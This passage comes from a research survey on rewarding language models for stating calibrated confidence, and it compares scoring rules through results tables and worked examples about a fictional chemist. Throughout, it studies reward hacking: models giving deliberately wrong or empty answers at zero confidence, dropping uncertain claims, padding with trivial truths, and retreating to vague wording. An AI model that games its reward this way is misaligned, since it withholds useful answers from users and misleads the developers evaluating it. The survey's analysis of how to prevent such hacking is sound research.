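Scoring confidence against the model's own belief is practical because it needs no labels. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning requires only a model, a set of questions, and other models to help prepare the data. Scoring against belief can also cover claims that nobody can verify. If no record of Ödmark's birth survives, a checker that marks the birthplace as unsupported teaches the model to doubt it whether or not it is true, but sampling the model's answers still gives a measure of its belief.

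Yona and colleagues add two arguments in principle for scoring confidence against the model's own belief. Scoring against the facts requires a model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can't, it has to hedge them all equally, which they consider useless. They also argue that if a model had learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels and had high confidence in them, hedging would misrepresent its internal state. Eikema and colleagues prefer to leave the accuracy of the beliefs to other training and use their own training to make the model express them.

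A uniform hedge is more useful than the first argument implies. If a model is equally sure of all its claims but only 60% are true, the museum editor will print them all when they are stated plainly, for an average loss of 0.4. If each claim is marked "60%", she will leave them all out, and the average loss falls to 0.3. The second argument is stronger for someone studying the model than for someone studying the chemist. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong and mislead its users.

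A model's answers can also agree with each other for reasons other than knowledge. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be consistent reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If a question assumes Ödmark's medal is real, 20 answers that go along with the assumption will look like a firm belief.

A developer could train for faithfulness and then use labelled examples to convert beliefs into probabilities of truth. For instance, if 80% of the claims a model repeats in every sample are true, the conversion changes their belief score from 1 to 0.8. But it can't separate the true claims in that group from the false ones, because they all have the same belief score. Training on truth can do better only if the model has other information that distinguishes them.

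### Does training on one target improve the other?

Some evidence suggests that rewarding truth helps faithfulness. In preliminary runs of the reinforcement learning method with Llama, dropping the Brier term for truth lowered cMFG* from 0.65 to 0.62 and worsened the Brier score from 0.51 to 0.56. Dropping the bonus for right answers lowered cMFG* to 0.61 and accuracy from 39% to 27%. The differences in faithfulness are small. Every run also kept the faithfulness reward, so these runs don't show whether training on truth alone would make a model faithful.

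The evidence in the other direction is somewhat stronger. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to state a confidence based on the agreement between ten samples. On new TriviaQA questions, this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.774. When the researchers shuffled the training confidences between questions, the AUROC was 0.501, about chance, so the model had learned from the confidence values and not just the format. But this was one run of an exploratory second attempt. The preregistered version failed because it filtered out the low-confidence examples, which left too little variation to learn from.

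Band and colleagues trained a model first on agreement between its own paragraphs and then on the right answers, and the second stage lowered the ECE on every test. That order makes sense when labels are scarce, because the model can learn to vary its confidence from agreement, and the labels can then correct the mistakes it makes consistently.

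## Can a model score better by answering wrongly on purpose?

Scoring confidence against the truth can correct the mistakes a model makes consistently. But the model writes both the answer and the confidence, and it can improve its score by changing either. A proper scoring rule guarantees only that, once the model has chosen an answer, it scores best on average by stating the true chance that the answer is correct.

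Suppose someone asks a model when Karin Ödmark took her doctorate, and its best answer, 1924, has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the reward is minus the Brier score, answering 1924 with a confidence of 0.6 gets an average reward of −0.24. The model could score better by answering 1066 with a confidence of 0. That answer is certain to be wrong, so the stated confidence is exactly right and the reward is 0, the highest possible.

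In general, an honest confidence earns −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that the answer is right. This is 0 when p is 1, but also when p is 0. A model can rarely be sure of giving a right answer, but it can always be sure of giving a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking: the model answers wrongly on purpose, or declines to answer, because low confidence in a wrong answer scores well. (Declining works just as well if the checker marks "I don't know" as wrong.)

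Models have learned to score better by answering wrongly. One experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* started with a version of Qwen2.5 7B that got 63.0% of HotpotQA questions right, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on either the Brier score or the log score alone. With either score, it got at most 0.03% of the answers right on any of four question sets.

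The collapsed Qwen2.5 7B had a Brier score of 0.00 and an ECE of 0.00, so the training would have looked like a complete success judged by calibration alone. A penalty for moving too far from the original model might slow the collapse, but the reward would still favour wrong answers.

### Adding a reward for being right

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is the method that *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes. It adds one point for a right answer:

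v − (v − q)²

where v is the outcome and q the stated confidence, as before. This is the same as Wu and colleagues' reward, under which an honest model earns p² on average. Answering 1924 earns 0.36, and answering 1066 still earns 0.

The theorem behind RLCR shows that, for any answer, the best confidence to state is the chance that the answer is right. It also shows that, among answers with honest confidences, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected score.

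The proof also covers other scoring rules. Let S(q, v) be the penalty that a proper rule gives, and let λ be the bonus for a right answer. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

and the slope of W is

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

The slope has no other terms because p is already the best confidence to state, so a tiny change in the stated confidence doesn't change the expected penalty. So a more accurate answer never scores worse if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p.

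For the Brier score, that difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. It is never more than 1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. For the log score, the difference is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0. No finite bonus is enough in that case, which is why the theorem requires a bounded rule.

In practice, the size of the bonus matters more than whether the scoring rule is bounded. With a bonus of 10 points, the log version fails only when p is below about 0.00005, and few questions leave a model with so little chance of being right. A bounded rule also fails if the bonus is too small. The Brier score, for example, fails with a bonus of half a point.

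### What RLCR achieved

RLCR's developers trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs. The developers left out one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for right answers only, then trained a separate 7B classifier to predict when that model was right. The last two columns are averages over six question sets that the models hadn't trained on.

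| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed almost all of the calibration error. Discrimination improved less. A forecaster that always stated 0.621 would have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's 0.21 is only moderately better. On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the classifier had an equally good ECE and a better AUROC.

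Only a small part of the gain seems to come from the prompt's instruction to analyse uncertainty before stating a confidence, rather than from the reward. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when it skipped this analysis. Adding the same kind of analysis to the model trained on right answers alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Another test was whether a model's confidences were consistent with each other. If a model gives several different answers to the same question and only one can be right, its confidences in them shouldn't add up to more than 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals were close to 1. On unfamiliar question sets they were often higher, though less so than for the model trained on right answers alone.

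The results vary between models. For OLMo 2 7B, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the reward for right answers only. RLCR's advantage was smaller for Qwen3 8B, with an ECE of 0.23 against 0.36, and its Brier score of 0.28 was worse than the 0.24 from always stating the same confidence. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and training may produce a much worse one.

### A task where the log score made a model give up

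*Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a guessing game to test whether an unbounded scoring rule causes trouble in practice. A hidden process repeatedly draws one of five options, with fixed but unknown probabilities. The model sees between zero and five past draws, predicts the next one and states its confidence. It can instead answer −1, which is never right, with a confidence of 0.

The developers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 of these games, once with the Brier version of the reward and once with the log version. The model trained with the Brier reward got 34.4% of its predictions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The model trained with the log reward answered −1 almost every time and got 0% right.

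The arithmetic predicts this. With one point for a right answer plus the log score, an honest model earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average, which is below zero until p reaches about 0.65. A prediction in this game is rarely that safe. If all sets of probabilities for the five options are equally likely, even five identical draws in a row give the same option only a 0.6 chance of coming up next. Answering −1 would then be the best policy in every game.

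On HotpotQA, the same log reward caused no collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and the ECE was 0.07. RLCR's developers conclude that hacking depends on the data and model size. However, their test might have missed partial hacking, because the test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them. A model that had given up only on questions with missing paragraphs would still have scored well.

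### How large the reward for a right answer must be

RLCR pays the same bonus for a right answer whatever confidence the model states. Tan and colleagues drop that restriction. In their setting, a right answer with stated confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q), for any two smooth functions f and g. They call the pair non-hackable if honest confidence is always best and the honest expected reward never falls as p rises. They prove that this holds exactly when

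f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0 for every q between 0 and 1

and f is at least as large as g as q approaches 0.

The equation makes the scheme proper by ensuring that, at q = p, the expected gain from stating slightly more confidence exactly cancels the expected loss. The inequality means that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises it for a wrong one. The gap between f and g therefore never narrows as confidence rises, so it only needs to be checked near zero confidence, where a right answer must score at least as high as a wrong one.

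The Brier score on its own fails this check, because a right answer with a confidence of 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. RLCR only just passes, because it adds one point for a right answer, which brings both rewards to 0. Rewards that average Kalai and colleagues' penalty over many thresholds also pass, since f and g are both 0 at a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues show that every non-hackable scheme is such an average plus two constants, where the constant for right answers is at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

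To see what happens when a scheme fails, give one point for a right answer and subtract k times the Brier score. An honest model then earns

p − kp(1 − p)

on average. The slope is 1 − k + 2kp, which starts at 1 − k when p is 0, so the reward rises throughout only if k is at most 1. For larger k, it falls until p = (k − 1)/(2k) and gets back to zero at p = 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, it falls until p is 0.25, and a deliberately wrong answer pays better until p is 0.5.

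Suppose someone asks separately for Ödmark's birthplace, the year of her doctorate and the name of her medal, and the model's best answers have chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The expected rewards for honest answers are:

| Reward | Birthplace | Doctorate | Medal | Wrong on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Right answer, Brier score × 1 (RLCR) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |
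| Right answer, Brier score × 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Right answer, log score × 1 | 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.30 | 0 |

With the doubled Brier score, the model should answer the first two questions and give up on the medal question. With the log score, it should also give up on the doctorate question.

A model could also give up only partly, by answering properly half the time, writing gibberish the other half and halving its stated confidence to match. This is never the best choice, because the honest reward of a strictly proper scheme, plotted against the chance of being right, is a curve that bends upwards. The highest point on any stretch of such a curve is at one end, so the model does best either to try as hard as it can or to make sure it fails.

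### Hacking or sensible caution?

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 doesn't mislead anyone, and "I don't know" may be what the user needs. With k = 2, the model scores best by declining when its chance of being right is below 0.5. Kalai and colleagues deliberately create the same effect by deducting one point for a wrong answer. In general, multiplying the Brier score by k gives the same threshold as deducting k − 1 points for a wrong answer.

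Tan and colleagues accept that some developers will want this, and show how to build a scheme whose honest reward falls as the chance of being right increases to a chosen point, then rises. The model should start answering only when its chance is high enough for the reward to climb back to what a surely wrong answer earns. In schemes based on the Brier score, that chance is twice the turning point, so a developer who wants a model to answer whenever its chance is above 0.5 should place the turning point at 0.25.

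A threshold is harmful when nobody intended it, because a model that stops attempting hard questions during training gets no practice at them. If it gives up on only some questions, the developers may not notice, because its overall accuracy may still rise as it improves on the rest.

### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with a range of schemes. For HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two sources at random from each question, which makes the question harder if the answer depended on them. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems. The numbers are percentages of right answers:

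| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | HotpotQA | BigMath: hard | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 | 32.3 | 53.1 |
| Log-1 (log score × 1) | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Brier-2 (Brier score × 2) | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Log score × 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 65.4 | 31.4 | 53.3 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 | 31.2 | 51.1 |
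| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 31.7 | 33.1 |

Under Log-1 and Brier-2, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose when its chance of being right is below a threshold, which is 0.65 for Log-1 and 0.5 for Brier-2. The results on HotpotQA-Modified closely match this theory. With Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. With Log-1, it did worse at every level of difficulty. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

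The log score doesn't reward deliberate wrong answers if its weight is small enough and the model can't state a confidence too close to 0. In these experiments, the lowest possible confidence was 1/202. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right answer at that confidence scores exactly 0, and a wrong one scores slightly less. This version lost almost nothing on any of the four question sets.

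Two results are harder to explain. On the hard BigMath problems, where the model was right only about a third of the time, Brier-2 should have favored giving up, yet accuracy hardly changed. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero under both hackable schemes, even on easy problems, which the model could learn to solve about half the time. The model may have started training below the threshold on most of these problems, given up on them, and never improved enough to make trying worthwhile. Tan and colleagues leave for future work the question of when hacking appears.

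The hybrid, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is provably non-hackable, but it lost 20 points on the easy DeepMath problems. The theorem guarantees that a better answer earns a higher reward, but not by how much. For the medal question, an honest attempt under the hybrid earns only 0.02 more than a deliberately wrong answer, compared with 0.04 under RLCR and 0.2 when the reward counts only right answers. A difference that small may be too weak a signal for a model that is still bad at the task.

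### Choosing which way to be wrong

Tan and colleagues also arrange non-hackable schemes on a spectrum, from those that penalize overconfidence less to those that penalize underconfidence less. The reward for right answers only, which doesn't depend on confidence, is at the overconfident end. The Overconfidence-k family of rules comes next and gets closer to that reward as k grows. RLCR is in the middle, followed by the Underconfidence-k family and finally the hybrid.

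For the doctorate, with its 0.6 chance, the expected losses from stating 0.8 or 0.4 are:

| Scheme | Loss from stating 0.8 | Loss from stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

The spectrum matters when training doesn't get the confidence exactly right. On BigMath, the model trained only for right answers was the most overconfident, the one trained with Overconfidence-1000 was slightly less so, and the models trained with RLCR and with the hybrid were well calibrated.

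Confidence relative to accuracy fell along the spectrum in much the same way for other question sets and for two other small models. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many answers were in the wrong format and so counted against accuracy. The schemes' names are relative, because moving towards the underconfident end mostly corrected the models' overconfidence and didn't make them underconfident.

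### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Another way to prevent hacking is to keep the reward from affecting the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes its answer. In a separate step, it reads the question and its answer and writes a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score of that confidence, with values limited to keep the logarithm finite. PPO then trains the model to write well-judged confidences for the answer it is given.

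A pure log score doesn't reward being right, so by the earlier arithmetic, a deliberately wrong answer should score best on every question the model isn't certain about. But each update changes only how likely the model is to state a particular confidence after a particular answer. If the model wrongly answers 1066 and then states a confidence of 0, it gets a high reward, and training makes it more likely to state 0 after 1066 but no more likely to answer 1066.

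After this training, Llama 3 8B's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. For four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +1.4 percentage points. The same network writes the answers and the confidences, so training on one could accidentally disturb the other, but these changes in accuracy are small and go in both directions.

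A second arm of the experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reduced a model's accuracy to zero provides a more direct test. It used the same starting model and Brier reward, but the updates covered only the analysis of uncertainty and the stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, so excluding the answer from the updates was enough to prevent the collapse.

Calibration was worse than with RLCR, with an ECE of 0.08 compared with 0.03. The AUROC was also worse, at 0.53 compared with 0.69, so the model could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR's developers suggest that a model already trained for accuracy may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other. Bani-Harouni and colleagues started with an ordinary chat model and got much better discrimination on TriviaQA. This fits the first suggestion, but their questions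 and scoring rule were also different.

It is also unclear how far the learned confidence carries over to other questions. Training on TriviaQA lowered the ECE of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions. On common-sense questions, ECE worsened slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, though AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

If training leaves the answer unchanged, the model can't raise its score by answering wrongly, but the reward would still favour wrong answers if a developer later applied it to the whole response. This stage of training also can't improve accuracy. A developer who also wants to improve accuracy has to train for it separately, or use a reward that passes Tan and colleagues' check.

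### One answer to a set question

The guarantees for RLCR and other non-hackable schemes apply when a model gives one answer to a question someone else chose and the checker marks that answer wholly right or wholly wrong. Tan and colleagues point out that the guarantees don't cover partial credit, which an answer like "in the 1920s" might deserve when the question asks for a year. It is also unclear what confidence a model should state when a question has no answer in its sources. The model could say with a confidence of 1 that there isn't enough information, or guess with a confidence near 0. A checker that accepts only a named answer would mark the first response as confidently wrong, even if it is true.

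The model can also raise its score by choosing easier claims. In a biography of Ödmark, for example, it can leave out the year of her doctorate, because nobody has asked for it.

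## Can a model score better by choosing its claims?

If a user asks for the year of Karin Ödmark's doctorate, the model can only give a year or refuse. When writing her biography, it chooses which facts to include, how precisely to state them and how many claims to make. A proper scoring rule grades the stated confidences only after the model has made these choices. Whether the choices can raise the reward depends on how the reward combines the scores of separate claims.

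### Sum, average or cost per claim

The arithmetic here is a worked example, not a result from a published paper. It assumes that the model states its confidence honestly, so only its choice of claims can vary.

If the reward is the sum of the negative Brier scores, the model gets the best total by making no claims. If it is the sum of 2qv − q², a claim with chance p of being true, stated with confidence p, adds p² on average, so the model can raise its total by padding the answer with more claims. Averaging 2qv − q² over the claims gives 0.40 for all three and 0.81 for the birthplace alone. Dropping a claim that scores below the average raises the average, so the model gains by dropping its least certain claim, then the next, until only the most certain one is left.

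With the sum of 2qv − q², a fixed cost of c per claim sets a cut-off at p = √c, so a cost of 0.25 drops only the medal. The table compares several versions of the biography:

| Biography | Sum of −Brier | Sum of 2qv − q² | Average of 2qv − q² | Sum of 2qv − q², cost 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Birthplace only | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Birthplace and doctorate | −0.33 | 1.17 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
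| All three claims | −0.49 | 1.21 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| All three, "in the 1920s" for the year | −0.34 | 1.66 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| All three, plus "she was a chemist" | −0.49 | 2.21 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| All three, with the birthplace stated twice | −0.58 | 2.02 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

The penalty for each claim removes the reason to add unlikely claims, but the last three rows of the table still score higher than an honest choice among the original claims. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because a reward that depends only on confidence and truth is highest for a claim that is certain to be true. A penalty high enough to discourage "she was a chemist" would therefore discourage every other claim too.

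CURE, the method that trains a model to write a list of claims with confidences, charges 0.6 per claim in its last stage. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, which puts the cut-off at 0.6. Ödmark's birthplace is worth 0.3, the medal −0.4, and the doctorate exactly 0. (CURE's filter later removes every claim below 0.8, so training also rewards claims between 0.6 and 0.8 that the reader never sees.)

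The same 0.6 penalty discourages extra claims much less in the joint reward that *Think Through Uncertainty* tried and rejected. That reward adds 1 − (v − q)² for each claim, so an honest claim earns 1 + p² − 0.6 on average, which is at least 0.4 even if the claim is certainly false. Padding could therefore have caused some of the trouble with joint training, but the paper doesn't report how many claims those models made.

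### Leaving out the risky claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give more accurate long answers. In one of their baselines, the model wrote ten answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest precision, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Average precision over six test sets rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The training also taught the model a new reasoning format, so the selection may not explain the whole fall. When training on pairs of answers, Chen and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%, because otherwise the better answer tends to be the shorter one and the model learns to be brief.

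*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same problem in its experiments, where the model often avoided errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. CURE's results also fit the arithmetic. When the penalty for each claim was 1, even a true claim added nothing to the score, and the model became conservative and recalled fewer facts.

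A small change to the precision formula can stop it from pushing a model towards a single claim. Chen and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by the total plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. Under plain precision, the Ödmark biography scores best with the birthplace alone, at an expected 0.9, compared with 0.75 for two claims and 0.57 for three. Adding one to the denominator changes the expected scores to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.43, so two claims score best. This may partly explain why their model made more supported claims when reinforcement learning rewarded only this version of precision.

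*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with each of five published methods. After training with one of them, FAITH, the model made an average of 0.6 claims per biography, down from 27.6, and had the highest precision of all the models. FAITH trains on very short answers, so the drop was not purely a result of the model learning that making fewer claims raises its score.

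Scorers have to decide how to count answers that make no claims, because the choice can greatly change the result. On a set of more general requests, FAITH's precision was 0.101 when those answers counted as zero. Leaving them out raised it to 0.781, above the untrained model's 0.618.

Omitting a claim is sometimes reasonable. Most readers would rather not see a medal with a 0.2 chance of being real, at least if the biography can't mark it as doubtful. But stating confidence is meant to let the model include the doctorate at 0.6 and leave the decision to the reader, and a reward based on an average discourages that.

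### Trivial and irrelevant truths

In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was and gave a detailed, precise answer that was nearly useless. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details of his work were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues then measured how much of this they could prevent. Their full reward combines precision, a bonus for detail that grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, and a bonus if a judge model prefers the answer over the untrained model's. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer.

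| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail bonus to precision raised both precision and measured detail, but the answers got worse. Chen and colleagues found that they contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. This is good evidence that models pad their answers with safe claims when the reward allows it. The rewards didn't involve stated confidence, but a scoring rule that awards p² per claim has the same weakness.

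Amatya and colleagues found a similar weakness when they retrained Chen and colleagues' method. The reward rose with the number of "filler" claims in an answer, which are true but don't address the prompt. It's less clear that training made the model write more of them. The share of supported claims that were filler went from 12% to about 11% in biographies, and from 20% to 25% on general requests. Their run used only a tenth of the published training, and their relevance filter removed too many claims. Among the removed claims on which two human annotators agreed, only 55% were irrelevant. So the study shows that filler can raise the reward, but it provides little evidence of how much filler a longer run would add.

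CURE adds constraints intended to close this loophole. An answer gets −1, regardless of how its claims score, unless it keeps to the format and scores above 0.7 for relevance, verifiability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. An earlier stage of training rewards the same three properties, and relevance improved the most. However, the relevance judge in that stage gives one yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer, so a biography that answers the question could easily pass even if it also mentions a few facts about the dye industry. The verifiability check looks at each claim separately, but it doesn't exclude easy claims such as "she was a chemist", which are verifiable.

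Models that write from retrieved documents can also make safe claims by copying the documents' wording. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that rewarding models for being faithful to sources leads them to copy from those sources, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere.

### Vaguer wording and split facts

The evidence that vaguer claims improve scores is weaker. It comes mainly from Band and colleagues, who thought that "less precise" claims helped make their hedging models more accurate on biographies. Their published example, about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, is consistent with this. The factuality model gives five exact years, some of them in false statements, while the hedging model gives none and labels as "certain" the claim that he "had a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars".

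Band and colleagues didn't measure how precise the wording was, though, so this remains their interpretation. The scoring rule can't have started the gain in accuracy, which appeared before reinforcement learning, when the model had only learned to imitate hedged summaries. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy further, which could reflect either a real improvement or more vagueness encouraged by the reward.

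CURE's instructions encourage vague claims more openly. The prompt used to generate its first training examples includes a sample answer about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago. The answer gives a confidence of 0.4 that police killed two demonstrators the day before the riot and 0.95 that they killed several, with a note that the second version is much safer. Both claims go on the list, but only the vague one appears in the final text. CURE's last stage of training would also favor the vague claim, because it scores 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, while the precise one scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

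It's hard to call this cheating, since a careful historian would also write "several" if the sources disagreed. But the reward doesn't distinguish a sensible retreat to vaguer wording from an empty one. In another example from the CURE paper, someone asks which heavy metal song has the fastest tempo, and the model answers that a song by a band "like Slayer, Megadeth, or Death Angel" is likely to have it. The paper presents this as a claim that goes beyond the model's reasoning. The claim is also so loosely worded that almost any fast song would fit it, and the word "likely" makes it even harder to disprove.

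None of these studies reports whether training makes a model split one fact into several claims, but there are reasons to expect it. Amatya and colleagues note that VeriScore, the program Chen and colleagues use to extract and check claims, gives credit for repeated claims. CURE's model writes its own list of claims, so it determines how finely each fact is divided. The Haymarket list already contains two claims about the same killings, one precise and one vague.

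A small increase in splitting would be hard to detect. When Amatya and colleagues ran the extraction twice on the same answers, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two annotators in their study agreed that 24 of 300 extracted items weren't claims.

### Why LoVeC's answers didn't shrink

LoVeC rewards the average log score of the confidences that end each sentence, so by the arithmetic above it should favour leaving out doubtful sentences. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing Llama 3's answers on WildHallu before and after training:

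| Model | Words per answer | Factuality | Variety of meaning | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 134.3 | 0.72 | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 132.3 | 0.73 | 0.537 | 0.574 |
| GRPO | 130.6 | 0.73 | 0.569 | 0.567 |
| DPO | 133.5 | 0.74 | 0.540 | 0.534 |

They also read 100 answers from each model trained with reinforcement learning and found no systematic repetition, copying of the prompt or fixed templates. They concluded there was no evidence of reward hacking.

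The word count rules out the possibility that the model stopped saying much at all, but it can't detect vagueness, since "in the 1920s" is only one word longer than "in 1924". Factuality is a more useful check because vaguer or safer claims are more often true. A large shift towards them should have raised factuality by more than a point or two. This check could still miss a small shift, or one whose effect was cancelled out by some other change.

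Why the model didn't exploit the reward more is an open question. The explanations that follow are all untested.

One is that the model gains much less by choosing its claims than by choosing its tags. Under LoVeC's formula without its later adjustments, the Ödmark biography with honest tags has an expected reward of 9.3 out of 10. Tagging all three sentences with a 10 lowers the reward to 1.3, while keeping only the birthplace, with its honest tag, raises it from 9.3 to 9.5. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so a small difference could start to matter once the tags are good. Zhang and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, and the reward was still rising when they stopped.

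The prompts may also have helped. They specify a paragraph, and the untrained model's paragraphs are about 130 words long, so there were probably few one-sentence answers for GRPO to reinforce.

Zhang and colleagues also limited how far the model could change by adjusting less than 1% of its parameters and using a KL penalty. However, *Copying Is Not Grounding* cites work showing that such a penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking when the reward occasionally has very large errors.

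Finally, Zhang and colleagues mention additional rewards, including one for informativeness. Their published reward function contains only a small bonus for accuracy and a penalty for malformed tags, so it is unclear what the informativeness reward did. Training with a sum instead of the average, training for longer, or removing the KL penalty would help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues compared three scoring rules, but for those runs they report only how well confidence matched the ratings, not how the answers changed.

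### Paying for information

The simplest remedy is to reward informativeness directly. Chen and colleagues' results show that this works only if something else checks relevance, and that too much weight on detail brings the padding back. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* compared two such rewards. In the first, a judge model awarded a point if the new answer was more informative than one from before training. This hardly increased the number of claims. The second reward was the number of claims divided by the number in the old answer, capped at 1. It made the answers longer but raised the risk of false claims. The cap prevents endless padding, but a model that has dropped its risky claims could make up the number by splitting the safe ones.

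A judge that compares whole answers is also imprecise. Chen and colleagues found that using one raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but Amatya and colleagues saw little effect in their much shorter training. In their first run, which left out the relevance term, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. A second run that included the term showed the same pattern.

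#### A list of facts to cover

Another approach is to measure recall, the share of the important facts that an answer includes. Many tests of long answers approximate recall by dividing the number of supported claims by a fixed number K, usually the median number of claims that a group of models makes, and capping the result at 1. Until an answer has K supported claims, an irrelevant one adds as much to the score as an important one. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models, and therefore K, could change the combined precision and recall score of the same answers by more than 0.1.

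*Think Through Uncertainty* tests recall on FactRBench, which lists reference claims for each question. The paper varied the penalty per claim from 0 to 1 and the filter threshold from 0 to 0.8, and plotted accuracy against recall. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best trade-off overall. Raising the threshold then increased accuracy but lowered recall, without retraining. In all the settings the paper counts as viable, CURE did better than both the untrained model and Chen and colleagues' method.

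This is the most direct evidence that a penalty per claim can improve accuracy without leaving the answer nearly empty. But the plot doesn't show accuracy and recall for the same answers, because recall comes from FactRBench and accuracy is averaged over three other test sets. A model might leave out more on the difficult biographies, where accuracy rose most, than on the questions used to measure recall.

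Recall can also be used as a reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines recall against a checklist with a reward for truthfulness, and limits the checklist to verified facts that the original model can already express. This avoids encouraging the model to guess at facts it hasn't learned. But a true fact about Ödmark that the original model rarely states would probably be missing from the checklist, so the reward would not encourage the model to mention it.

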